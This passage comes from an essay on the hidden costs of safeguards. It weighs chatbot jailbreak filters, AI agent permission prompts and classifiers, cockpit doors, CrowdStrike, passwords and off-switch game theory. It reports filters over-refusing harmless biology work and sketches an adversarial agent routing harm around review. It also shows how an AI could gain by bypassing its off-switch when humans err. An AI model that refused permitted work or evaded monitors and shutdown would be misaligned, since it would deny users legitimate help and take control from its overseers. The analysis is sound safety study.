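A year later, some of the same researchers tried to make the method work with larger models, newer designs and better training procedures. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) tested 456 networks. In simulated driving, most of the ordinary networks completed all 200 runs without leaving the road in summer and winter, the conditions they had trained on. None of the networks trained against strong attacks could drive safely. In autumn and at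 night, conditions no network had seen in training, adversarial training made every design perform worse. The researchers concluded that the loss still outweighed the benefit by a factor of about ten.

The gesture experiment had one partial exception. The largest network, with 304 million parameters, got 85.9% of new gestures right after ordinary training and 88.9% after the most advanced adversarial training, so protection did not seem to reduce its accuracy on unattacked gestures. Its accuracy under attack rose from 20.8% to 89.7%. A much smaller network with ordinary training still did best on unattacked gestures, at 94.1%, so a developer with no adversary would have chosen that one.

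### Where adversarial examples help

Adversarial training can also help when data are limited. Tsipras and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on unaltered pictures when they had few training pictures, especially of handwritten digits. With more training pictures, the gain shrank and then became a loss. A network trained on little data may rely on accidental details, and training on altered pictures discourages this. Bird recordings may be a similar case, since the training data resemble the test data so poorly.

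Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared how well adversarially robust and ordinary networks trained on ImageNet could be reused for 12 new tasks. They kept each network's internal features fixed and trained only a simple final layer for each task. The robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet, but they matched or beat the ordinary ones on all 12 tasks. The largest gap was on CIFAR-100, where the robust networks classified 81.2% of pictures correctly and the ordinary ones 60.1%. When the researchers retrained the whole network, the gap narrowed to 89.2% against 86.2%.

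However, the researchers chose the strength of the imaginary attacker separately for each task, by trying several strengths and keeping the one that produced the most accurate network. The best strength varied across tasks by a factor of ten or more. Choosing it this way tunes the network for ordinary use, and the network may offer little protection against a real attacker, who has no reason to stay within the chosen limit.

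*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) went further and gave up the worst-case objective. Its method, AdvProp, trains on both altered and ordinary pictures. The two kinds have different statistics, so the network adjusts the scale of its internal signals separately for each. With one large network, this raised accuracy by 0.7 points on ordinary ImageNet, 6.5 points on pictures with artificial corruptions such as blur, and 7.0 points on a set of unusually difficult photographs. The original method needed about seven times as much computation as ordinary training, but *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reduced this to about the same amount.

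Work on attacks can therefore improve a system even when nobody is attacking it. But in each of these successes, the researchers measured ordinary performance and adjusted the method to raise it, rather than designing for the strongest attacker and assuming that ordinary performance would improve too.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) shows theoretically that a simplified language-model-like network, once adversarially trained, can resist attacks on tasks it has never seen without further adversarial training. Ordinary training can't achieve this even with unlimited data. If large models behave similarly, a developer could adversarially train a model once and keep the protection across many uses.

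### Filters around a chatbot

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and some also add filters, which are separate classifiers that check users' messages and the model's answers. These filters have to withstand jailbreaks, especially universal ones that work for nearly every dangerous question on a subject.

People who ask harmless questions would not get dangerous answers even without these safeguards, but the safeguards can keep them from getting useful ones. The same-harm condition is therefore the main one to check here.

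*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first filters of this kind, which were trained on examples that language models generated from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The forbidden subjects were related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic then offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But this prototype would also have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

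An improved version, limited to chemical weapons, added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The researchers had widened the list of permitted subjects, adjusted the blocking thresholds and used more varied training data. They also set limits on false alarms before choosing the thresholds, so the design accounted for ordinary use. The filters increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, the protected model resisted more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% when it relied on its safety training alone.

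The best figures for resisting attacks and for avoiding refusals come from different versions of the system, so it would be wrong to combine them. The version that withstood 3,000 hours of human attacks refused 44% of traffic, while the one with few refusals faced mainly automated tests. The improved method refused about 1.74% when it used the broader constitution that the human testers had faced. The 0.38-point increase was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase for harmless questions about chemistry.

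A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four designs, all with human attackers. The table restates their results.

| Design | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Refusals per 100,000 real requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Previous generation | 100 | 18.7 | 73 |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 38 |
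| Cheap filter, then an expensive one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 36 |
| Final version | 3.5 | 5.1 | 50 |

In the final version, a very simple classifier uses signals the chatbot already computes while it writes an answer. It passes the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter, and a combined score decides whether to block. A false alarm at the screening stage therefore uses a little more computing but doesn't by itself cause a refusal. If the previous generation added roughly the 23.7% in computing that Sharma and colleagues reported, the final version adds less than 1%.

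The improvement in refusals is smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but in their own test the previous generation refused only 0.073%. Two of the other designs refused less than the final one. The counts of weaknesses are also small, with 13 found in the previous generation and one in the final version, which testers attacked fewer times. Still, the final version refused less than the previous generation and was apparently harder to defeat, so there is no fixed trade-off between protection and everyday performance.

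Filters have an advantage over the classifiers in the picture experiments because they can apply extra checks only to suspicious inputs. A similar approach works for pictures. Among the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Bunzel compared under the 8-step limit, a hybrid of a robust network and an ordinary one came closest to the best ordinary network.

Even when a filter refuses very few requests, most of its refusals can be mistakes. If one request in 100,000 is an attempt to build a weapon and the filter catches it, then at the final version's refusal rate it would also refuse 49 harmless requests for every 100,000 it receives.

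### Filters in daily use

An average over all traffic can also hide a large loss for a small group. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's filters covered all of biology and cybersecurity. A blocked request could go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* describes the filters as "tuned first for robustness" and warns that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. According to Tech Jack Solutions, early company figures showed such a switch in fewer than 5% of sessions. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many requests and the new filters covered far more subjects.

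A pseudonymous tester, seconds0, gave 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test to Fable 5. The filters blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The sample is small, and many of the blocks were probably deliberate policy rather than classifier errors, since Anthropic had chosen to redirect every biology topic. Whether deliberate or not, the blocks would have kept a biology teacher from using the new model for their subject.

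Other blocks are harder to explain as policy. Mike Famulare of the Institute for Disease Modeling reported that the filter switched models at the start of nearly every session on his account, including one in which he had typed only "hello", according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the filters also lowered Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a reasoning test made up of graduate-level science questions, from 93.2% to 55.6%. The score probably fell because blocked questions were counted as wrong, not because the model had become worse at reasoning.

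On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, the loss was much smaller because Opus 4.8 took over the blocked tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those it took over. The combined score was 22.0%, which implies that the filters diverted about 15% of the tasks. These results measure only the effect of filters. Training a model to refuse could affect its reasoning in other ways.

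A false alarm does much less harm when the blocked request goes to a weaker model, since the user loses only the difference between the two models. Anthropic has since reduced that difference by sending blocked requests to Opus 5, which is capable in general but less so in biology, as its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains. For Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which have their own filters, Anthropic also considers how much it trusts an account, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A biologist with a long record of legitimate work could then face fewer blocks than a stranger asking the same question, although an attacker who took over the biologist's account might benefit too.

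## Security measures that cause accidents

When a filter wrongly blocks a chemist's question, the chemist has to look for the answer elsewhere. Some safeguards do more harm by causing accidents, and others irritate people until people work around them. The accidents violate the same-harm condition, and the workarounds violate the same-safeguard condition. Builders, airlines and computer companies have dealt with both problems for decades, and developers of AI agents are starting to face them too.

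### Locks that open or stay shut

When the power fails, a *fail-safe* electric lock unlocks and a *fail-secure* one stays locked. iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022), a guide to door hardware, points out that a fail-safe lock on an outside door lets anyone in whenever the power is off. A fail-secure lock keeps out a burglar who cuts the power, but it could trap people in a fire if it also controlled the way out. Which lock is the cautious choice depends on whether the person choosing it considers a burglary or a fire the worst case.

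Builders can usually avoid the conflict. An inside handle can pull back the latch mechanically, regardless of the state of the lock's electric part, so people can always leave and the lock only controls who comes in. According to The Construction Specifier's *Fail safe vs. fail secure*, most hardware works this way, so the choice between fail-safe and fail-secure locks depends more on security than on fire safety.

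Stairwell doors are a harder case because a building's managers may want to keep people on the stairs from entering every floor, but someone who meets smoke on the way down must be able to leave at another floor. These doors therefore have fail-safe locks, which keep the stair-side lever locked only while they have power, and a fire alarm cuts the power. According to iDigHardware's *Fail safe vs fail secure* (2012, since updated), the 2024 International Building Code requires these locks to open on a fire alarm, a power failure or a signal from emergency staff. The code requires this even though an intruder on the stairs could presumably get onto a locked floor by setting off the alarm.

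Suppose a separate program reviews each command before an AI agent runs it. If the agent carries on unreviewed whenever the reviewer crashes, an attacker has a reason to crash the reviewer. If the agent stops immediately, an ordinary outage can leave customers' records half updated. A developer could avoid much of this by letting the agent undo its current task, but not start anything new, while the reviewer is down.

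### Reinforced cockpit doors

After hijackers seized four airliners on 11 September 2001, governments wanted cockpit doors that nobody could break down. From November 2003, an international standard required larger passenger aircraft to have doors that resisted small-arms fire, grenade fragments and forced entry. A US team of aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants had considered whether such doors would create new dangers and concluded that these were small compared with the risk of another hijacking.

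BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the official French report on the Germanwings crash, describes the cockpit door lock on an Airbus A320. To request entry, a crew member enters a code on a keypad, which sounds a buzzer, and a pilot decides whether to open the door. If the pilots might be unconscious, the crew member enters an emergency code instead. The buzzer then sounds for 15 seconds, and if nobody in the cockpit responds, the door unlocks for five seconds. A pilot can refuse entry by moving a switch to LOCK, which also disables the keypad for five minutes. The door unlocks if its locking system loses power.

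The designers planned for ordinary failures, including unconscious pilots and a dead power supply. They also planned for hijackers, who might force a flight attendant to reveal the emergency code, so the pilot's switch overrides the code. But the override works no matter who is holding the switch.

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit. The co-pilot, who had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet 29 seconds later. Four minutes after the captain left, the voice recorder picked up the buzzer for requesting entry to the cockpit, followed by interphone calls, knocking and then violent blows on the door. The aircraft hit a mountain six and a half minutes after the buzzer, killing all 150 people on board.

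The crash was a deliberate attack, so it is not an example of a safeguard failing when there is no attacker. The door kept attackers out of the cockpit by giving control to whoever was inside, who in this case was the attacker. BEA found that regulators had not fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit when the doors were introduced. Regulators had a warning before this crash, in November 2013, when the captain of a Mozambican airliner did much the same thing while the co-pilot was in the toilet and someone knocked repeatedly on the door. That crash killed 33 people.

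A weaker door might not have saved either aircraft. In 1999 the captain of an EgyptAir flight got back into the cockpit during a dive and pulled back on the controls, but the co-pilot kept pushing the nose down, and all 217 people on board died. The Germanwings captain had several minutes to try to intervene, but the door kept him out.

Better cockpit doors are hard to design. BEA considered fingerprint readers, a key that a pilot would take when leaving the cockpit, and moving the door back so that the toilet was inside the protected area. It concluded that these ideas would either weaken security or cost money with little or no security benefit, and recommended no change to the door. FlightGlobal reported that EASA, Europe's aviation safety agency, also found no suitable alternative to the manual lock, though it acknowledged that nobody had fully assessed the lock's misuse from inside.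 Data from ten European airlines suggested that crews use the manual lock about once in 250,000 flights.

EASA instead recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times. A flight attendant could then open the door, and their presence might deter a suicidal pilot. BEA thought this would help but noted that pilots had crashed aircraft with a colleague sitting beside them, and that the rule gives one more person a chance to do harm.

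### Australia's smaller aircraft

*Operational and flight safety implications* (2007), an investigation by Australia's transport safety bureau (ATSB), describes a clearer case of a door endangering ordinary flights. Australia extended the requirement for reinforced doors to aircraft with 30 or more seats. In some of these, the pilots couldn't reach the lock from their seats. On the Saab 340B, a pilot often had to slide the seat back until the flight controls were out of reach to open the door. On the Embraer Brasilia, one operator left nobody watching the passengers whenever a pilot went out, because the only flight attendant on board had to stay locked in the cockpit to open the door again.

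If both pilots passed out on these aircraft, or on three other types, the cabin crew had no way into the cockpit. The ATSB counted 43 reports of pilots becoming incapacitated between January 2000 and July 2005, about eight a year, from causes that included stomach cramps and a lightning flash. In one case it happened to both pilots. In many of the others, a flight attendant had to enter the cockpit to help while the remaining pilot flew. In January 2005, the government had assessed the threat of a terrorist attack on regional airlines as low.

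The idea behind this door was defensible, but it was carried out badly. American rules already required an emergency way in for flight attendants and a way out for pilots if the door jammed. The Australian officials had copied the American strength requirements but left out these safety requirements, and the ATSB found no sign of a safety risk assessment. The officials later told investigators that including them would have had minimal effect on security. Australia could therefore have removed much of the danger while keeping the door.

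### Whether the door mattered on Helios 522

Only weak evidence supports the common claim that a locked cockpit door was to blame for the loss of Helios Airways flight 522. On 14 August 2005 the Boeing 737 left Cyprus for Athens with its cabin pressure control set to manual, so the cabin did not pressurize properly. The pilots lost consciousness soon after their last radio call, about 13 minutes into the flight. The autopilot flew the aircraft to Athens and kept it circling until the fuel ran out, and all 121 people on board died.

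AAIASB's *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006), the official Greek report, states that a fighter pilot flying alongside saw a man enter the cockpit nearly two minutes before the first engine stopped. The voice recorder had captured the sounds of someone using the emergency code to open the door. The man was a flight attendant who also held a commercial pilot's licence. He entered more than two and a half hours into the flight, and the aircraft crashed 15 minutes later. AVweb's *Helios Tragedy Compounded By Safety Measure*, an early account, had reported instead that the door kept the flight attendants out until an engine failed and the lock released.

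No one knows why the attendant entered the cockpit so late. The door may have delayed him, or he may not have tried it sooner. The emergency code worked when he used it, but the recorder kept only the last 30 minutes, so investigators could not tell whether he or anyone else had tried the door earlier. AAIASB called the delay puzzling and did not include the door among the causes, although it recommended that Cypriot airlines standardize how cabin crew get into the cockpit.

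### What the doors may have prevented

Judging whether the doors were worth having requires an estimate of how many hijackings they stop. Schneier on Security's *Cost/Benefit Analysis of Airline Security* quotes a US estimate that reinforced doors reduce the risk by 16.67% for $40 million a year, or $800,000 per life saved. By the same estimate, air marshals, armed officers who travel among the passengers, reduce the risk by 1.67% for $900 million, or $180 million per life saved. US regulators aim for between $1 million and $10 million per life saved.

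These figures imply that the doors save 50 lives a year and the marshals five. Both estimates assume about 300 deaths a year without the measures, roughly one attack on the scale of September 2001 every ten years. That assumption may be much too pessimistic, but at $10 million per life, the doors would be worth their cost even if the true figure were 24 deaths a year.

The calculation divides the cost by the lives saved, without subtracting deaths caused by the doors. The Mozambican and German crashes killed 183 people, or about 16 a year between November 2003 and March 2015. Even if we blame the doors for all of those deaths, they killed far fewer people than the estimated 50 they save each year. But the doors would kill more people than they save if hijackers would otherwise have killed fewer than about 100 people a year. This comparison is crude because it sets deaths worldwide against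 lives saved in the United States alone, but it shows how much the result depends on how many people hijackers would otherwise have killed, which nobody knows.

A cockpit door has to open when a pilot goes in or out. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, studied a second barrier that protects the cockpit at those times. The barrier appears highly cost-effective against hijackers, but it would not have stopped the Germanwings co-pilot, who was already inside.

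### Protective software that stopped ordinary computers

The doors seem to have been worthwhile on balance, though they had a fault that nobody knew how to remove easily. The CrowdStrike outage is different because a routine mistake caused it and the remedy was already familiar. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches for attacks on a company's computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty file of detection settings, and computers running Windows began to crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had already crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

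CrowdStrike published its analysis of the cause that August. The new settings used 21 pieces of information about each event, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier settings had accepted any value for the 21st, so the program had never tried to read it. The new settings required a particular value, so the program looked for it, read memory it should not have touched, and crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checks had missed the mismatch.

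Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts early, so that an attacker cannot easily hide from it or switch it off first. When an ordinary program crashes, it usually just closes, but when Falcon crashed, the whole computer crashed too, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted. Technicians often had to start them in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. Disk encryption, another security measure, slowed the repair because many machines also needed a recovery key.

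No attacker was involved in the outage. A company that had measured Falcon only by the attacks it stopped would have left the outage out of its calculations, which is a clear case of the same-harm condition failing. Falcon's deep access and its presence on every machine make it strong against an adversary, but they also made the mistake so damaging. The fault struck every copy at once, as did the faults that the Ethereum programs shared.

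Companies may still have good reason to use such software, because ransomware can also shut down an airline or a hospital, and the attackers may take the data too. CrowdStrike reported that it kept about 97% of its subscription revenue in the following months, though long contracts make that weak evidence of what its customers thought.

CrowdStrike was already more careful with new versions of the Falcon program, which it released in stages, letting customers stay one or two versions behind. But it sent detection settings to everyone at once because customers need them quickly when a new attack appears. Since the outage, it has released these settings in stages too and given customers more control over when they arrive. If it had first sent the faulty file to 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staged releases make the other 99% wait a little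 longer for protection against each new attack, which could matter if an attack spreads within minutes.

### More guards, less security

A natural response to an accident like this is to add safeguards, such as a second security program on each machine to catch the first one's mistakes. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan explained why such additions can backfire. He was writing about nuclear sites, where governments had called for more guards in response to the attacks of 2001.

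One of his reasons is that extra guards can share a failure with the rest or cause a new one. In particular, every guard is someone who might help a thief. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, died in 1984 at the hands of two of her own bodyguards. An invented example shows how this can limit the useful number of guards. Suppose that with *n* guards, the yearly chance of a successful attack from outside is 0.1/*n*, and that each guard has a yearly chance of 0.001 of stealing material. The total risk is roughly

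0.1/*n* + 0.001*n*.

The total risk is 2.5% with five guards, 2% with ten, and 3.3% with 30. Each new guard lowers the risk from outsiders, so someone who looked only at outside attacks would keep hiring. But after the tenth, each new guard adds more risk than they remove.

Sagan also argued that people take less care when they think somebody else is checking. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 90% of errors. Two such reviewers would miss only 1% if their mistakes were independent. But if each relies on the other and catches only 65%, together they miss 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12%, which is more than the 10% that one reviewer misses alone. Adding a second reviewer helps only if each still catches more than about 68%.

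The Y-12 nuclear complex in Tennessee had many layers of security, and people at each one seem to have assumed that another was working. In July 2012 three peace activists, one an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. The Energy Department's inspector general found that guards inside had heard the activists hammering on the wall and taken them for maintenance workers. False alarms were common, and a camera that should have shown the intruders had been broken for months.

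Sagan's remaining reason is that people who feel protected take more risks. If a backup halves the chance that a dangerous act causes an accident, but people then do it three times as often, accidents rise by half.

Other scholars were more optimistic. Martin Landau argued in 1969 that governments could build reliable organizations from unreliable parts if the parts failed independently. Todd La Porte and his colleagues studied aircraft carriers, where many people watch each landing and even junior sailors can stop it if they see something wrong. Overlapping checks seem to work well on carriers, where crews train constantly and their own lives depend on the result. La Porte thought Sagan's earlier work on nuclear accidents had drawn too sharp a contrast between optimists and pessimists.

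The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both think the result depends on whether the checks are independent and whether people keep paying attention. Sagan did not claim that redundancy always fails, and he could not have determined from his case histories how often it does. A site can improve both independence and attention without hiring anyone. It can require two people to be present whenever someone handles uranium, so that a single thief needs an accomplice, or send testers through the fence unannounced to find out whether guards respond. Similarly, a company adding a second AI reviewer can plant dangerous commands and measure how many the two reviewers catch together, instead of multiplying their separately measured error rates.

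### Changing passwords on schedule

People's reactions can also defeat a safeguard that has no technical fault. For years many organizations made employees change their passwords every few months, so that a stolen password would soon stop working. The reasoning is sound if each new password is unrelated to the old one.

Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter tested this in 2010 with records from the University of North Carolina, which had required users to change their passwords every three months. They obtained the scrambled passwords of more than 10,000 closed accounts, with between four and 15 successive passwords each, and unscrambled many of them. This gave them 7,752 accounts where they could try to work out a later password from an old one. Many people had changed a single digit or moved a symbol. For 17% of the accounts, the researchers could guess the next password in fewer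 than five tries, few enough to avoid being locked out of most websites. When they simulated an attacker who could test guesses on their own computer against a stolen password file, they broke 41% of the later passwords in about three seconds each.

The rule still helped in this experiment, because a thief limited to five guesses would have lost access to the other 83% of accounts. But a thief who steals a password usually uses it well before the next scheduled change.

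Scheduled changes help even less against someone who is guessing from scratch. Sonia Chiasson and Paul van Oorschot worked out in 2015 how much they could help at best. Suppose an attacker has time to try each of *N* possible passwords once. If the user never changes the password, the attacker is certain to find it. If the user picks a new random one after every single guess, each guess has a 1/*N* chance of being right, and the attacker fails every time with probability

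(1 − 1/*N*)^*N* ≈ 37%.

So even changing the password impractically often leaves the attacker a 63% chance of guessing it. Adding one random letter or digit to the password, and never changing it, would cut the chance from 100% to under 2%, because the attacker would have 62 times as many possibilities to try.

The burden pushes people into other bad habits. In 1999 Anne Adams and Angela Sasse reported on 139 questionnaires and 30 interviews about passwords at work. Half of the questionnaire respondents wrote their passwords down in some form. Adams and Sasse saw more than carelessness in this, because employees had more passwords than they could remember and nobody had explained the threats to them.

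NIST, the US standards agency, advised against scheduled password changes in 2017. In August 2025 it told organizations that follow its guidelines that they "shall not" require them. They must still force a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen a password. NIST also wants at least 15 characters where a password is the only protection, and a check against lists of common and leaked passwords, but no rules about mixing in symbols and capitals. Forcing changes only after evidence of theft keeps the useful part of the old rule and removes most of the irritation. However, it depends on noticing the theft, and a thief who stays quiet can keep using a stolen password for longer than before.

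### Warnings that people ignore or misread

Warnings depend on people's attention, which is limited, as their memory is. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied about 25 million warnings that the web browsers Chrome and Firefox showed in 2013. Users ignored between 7% and 23% of warnings about malware or fraudulent sites. When the browser warned that it could not confirm a site's identity, they carried on 33% of the time in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

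People evidently heeded some warnings. Warnings about a site's identity often came from harmless errors, such as an expired certificate, so many of the people who clicked through were right to. But a real attack would have looked the same. Akhawe and Felt concluded that the design of a warning matters a good deal. Google's engineers later showed this by rewriting Chrome's warning in plain words and making the safe choice more prominent, which raised the share of users who stayed safe by nearly 30 percentage points.

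When a horn sounded on Helios 522 because the cabin air was getting thin, the pilots reacted at once but mistook it for a different warning. On the Boeing 737, the same horn also warns on the ground that the aircraft isn't set up for takeoff, and a pilot may never hear it for any other reason in a whole career. The Helios pilots disconnected the autopilot and pulled back the throttles, as they would have done on a runway, then kept climbing without putting on their oxygen masks. Greece's accident investigation board, AAIASB, thought that the horn itself, which the pilots never silenced, had made it harder for them to think.

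Boeing knew that crews were confusing the two warnings. An Irish investigation had recommended adding a warning light, and Boeing replied in 2003 that it had no plans for one. In December 2004 a NASA office that collects pilots' reports also alerted Boeing to the confusion. A later review found 74 incidents between 1998 and 2004 in which cabin pressure set off the horn, and the passengers' masks also dropped in 29 of them. The share with dropped masks fell after 2001, which Boeing partly credited to its revised checklists. AAIASB still judged Boeing's measures inadequate. This is another case where a better version was available, because a separate sound would have kept all the benefit of the warning and removed the ambiguity.

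### Asking permission too often

Coding agents can ask a person for approval before they run a command or change a file. If the person reads every request, this protects against both a scheming agent and a clumsy one. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests.

That figure alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If only one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99.9% of them. We would need to know how many of the dangerous requests people approve, which we can't work out from the overall rate. But a person who has clicked "yes" a hundred times that day is unlikely to be studying each command, and Anthropic gave approval fatigue as a reason for changing the system.

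In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. This could be a sensible use of attention for tasks that people can undo, but it doesn't protect against a command that deletes a folder in a fraction of a second. Most of the people whose files Codex deleted had given it full access.

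Asking a user to approve fewer of an agent's requests can catch more of the harmful ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes 100 requests a day, and that the ten that delete files or touch customers' data carry 80% of the danger. A user who sees only those ten reads them properly and catches 90% of the harmful ones, or 72% of the total danger. A user who has to approve all 100 gets bored and catches half. The shorter list is better for an ordinary agent, which doesn't choose its mistakes to avoid review. An adversarial agent would look for a way to do its damage through the other 90 requests, so asking about everything might be better against it, even with a bored user.

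Developers have mostly responded by asking users for permission less often. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025, which cut permission requests by 84% in the company's own use, because an agent that can't reach anything important needs permission less often. In March 2026 it added an "auto mode", in which a classifier approves or blocks actions for the user. Like Anthropic's later chatbot filters, the classifier runs a slower check only on what a quick check has flagged. When it blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way, and after several blocks the agent goes back to asking the user.

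In Anthropic's tests, auto mode's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases (about nine) in which an agent had done more than its user wanted. Whether this makes auto mode a stronger or weaker safeguard depends on what it replaces. Someone who had switched off permission requests entirely would have missed all 52 cases, so for them it is a large improvement. It may be a step backwards for someone who reads every command before it touches an important database, and Anthropic advises against using it to replace careful human review there.

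## Safeguards that depend on a capable AI

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is an AI model, so it can block only the commands it recognizes as dangerous. A weaker model would miss more dangerous commands. Several proposals for controlling superintelligence also depend on an AI's abilities, but in these proposals it is the controlled AI that must be capable. It has to predict what people would approve of, judge how uncertain it should be, or notice that it has changed. These proposals are harder to apply to a weak system than to a superintelligent one, because the weak system lacks the abilities they require.

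### Three kinds of robustness to scale

The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant gave this problem a name. Garrabrant (2018), in *Robustness to Scale*, asks whether a safety proposal still works, or at least fails gracefully, when the AI's capabilities change. He distinguishes three properties:

- *Robustness to scaling up* means that the proposal doesn't depend on the AI being too weak to do something.
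- *Robustness to scaling down* means that it doesn't depend on the AI being capable enough.
- *Robustness to relative scale* means that it doesn't depend on the AI's parts being about equally capable.

The omnipotence test checks for the first property. The third property matters when one part of an AI suggests plans and another looks for flaws in them. If the part that suggests plans becomes much more capable, it may find plans that exploit the other part's blind spots.

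Garrabrant's example of a failure to scale down is an AI that predicts how people would judge its plans and carries out only those it predicts they would approve. With perfect predictions, it never does anything those people would reject. A weaker AI makes mistakes, and these can compound if each prediction depends on another, as when the AI predicts what a person would say after consulting a second predicted person, who has consulted a third. If each prediction is right 95% of the time and a single mistake spoils the answer, a chain of 20 predictions gives the right answer only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Garrabrant warns that such a system could pursue a seemingly random goal, even though nothing in it is hostile.

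He doesn't expect any scheme to keep working if the AI is too weak, so he asks for schemes that fail gracefully. The AI in his example could act only if several separate predictions agreed, although this would help little if they all contained the same mistake.

Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, commented on Garrabrant's post that the first two properties come down to whether the scheme breaks when the AI is optimal and whether it works *only* when the AI is optimal. Shimi has also extended the second question to whether a scheme works only when the scheme itself is optimal. Some researchers have argued that alignment reduces to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, because developers who understood everything in it could catch every bad plan before the AI acted. But this argument requires almost complete understanding. If developers could explain 90% of a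 network, the dangerous plan might be in the other 10%. Interpretability would still be useful, but the argument would no longer justify neglecting everything else.

### An AI that pauses itself

Arbital proposes an AI that pauses itself when it gains a new ability, so that safety doesn't depend on programmers reacting quickly. The design depends instead on the AI understanding its own abilities, which is a weakness when the design is applied to less capable systems.

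Suppose a coding agent reading a log file finds a password that would let it change a customer database. If the agent doesn't work out what the password opens, it won't pause, and it may later use the password by mistake. A database that accepts connections only from approved machines would keep the agent out whether or not the agent understood what it had found.

A weak agent may also pause too often. Suppose it gains a new ability in one session in 1,000, notices 90% of these gains, and pauses in 5% of all other sessions. In 10,000 sessions, it would pause for nine real gains and about 500 false alarms. Programmers would probably start approving without looking.

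### The off-switch game

Theorists have worked out in more detail what it takes for an AI to have a reason to let people switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that is considering one action, whose value to a person is U. The person knows U but can't write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot wants whatever is best for the person, and it has three options:

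1. It can act immediately, bypassing the off-switch. This is worth U.
2. It can switch itself off. This is worth 0.
3. It can defer, which means telling the person its plan and waiting. The person then either allows the action, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Deferring to a person who never makes a mistake is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person allows every good action and stops every bad one.

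Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to such a person is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the robot believes. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the person's choice gives the robot information about U. But the robot has to recognize the choice as information. If it thought the switch went off at random half the time, deferring would seem to be worth only half of 2, and the robot would prefer to bypass the switch.

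Real people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability q, good actions go ahead with probability 1 − q and bad ones with probability q, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − q) − 0.4 × 10 × q = 6 − 10q.

This is more than 2 only when q is below 0.4. If the person is less reliable than that, even a robot that understands the situation perfectly does better by ignoring the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off-switch.

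*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) models a person who makes the two kinds of mistake at different rates. If the person sometimes stops good actions but never allows bad ones, deferring in the example is worth 6 − 6q. If the person sometimes allows bad actions but never stops good ones, it is worth 6 − 4q. Someone who approves everything, like the tired user of a coding agent, always allows bad actions, so q is 1 in the second formula and deferring is worth 2, the same as acting. The robot then has no reason to bypass the switch, but the switch gives no protection because the person never uses it.

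### A robot that is certain and wrong

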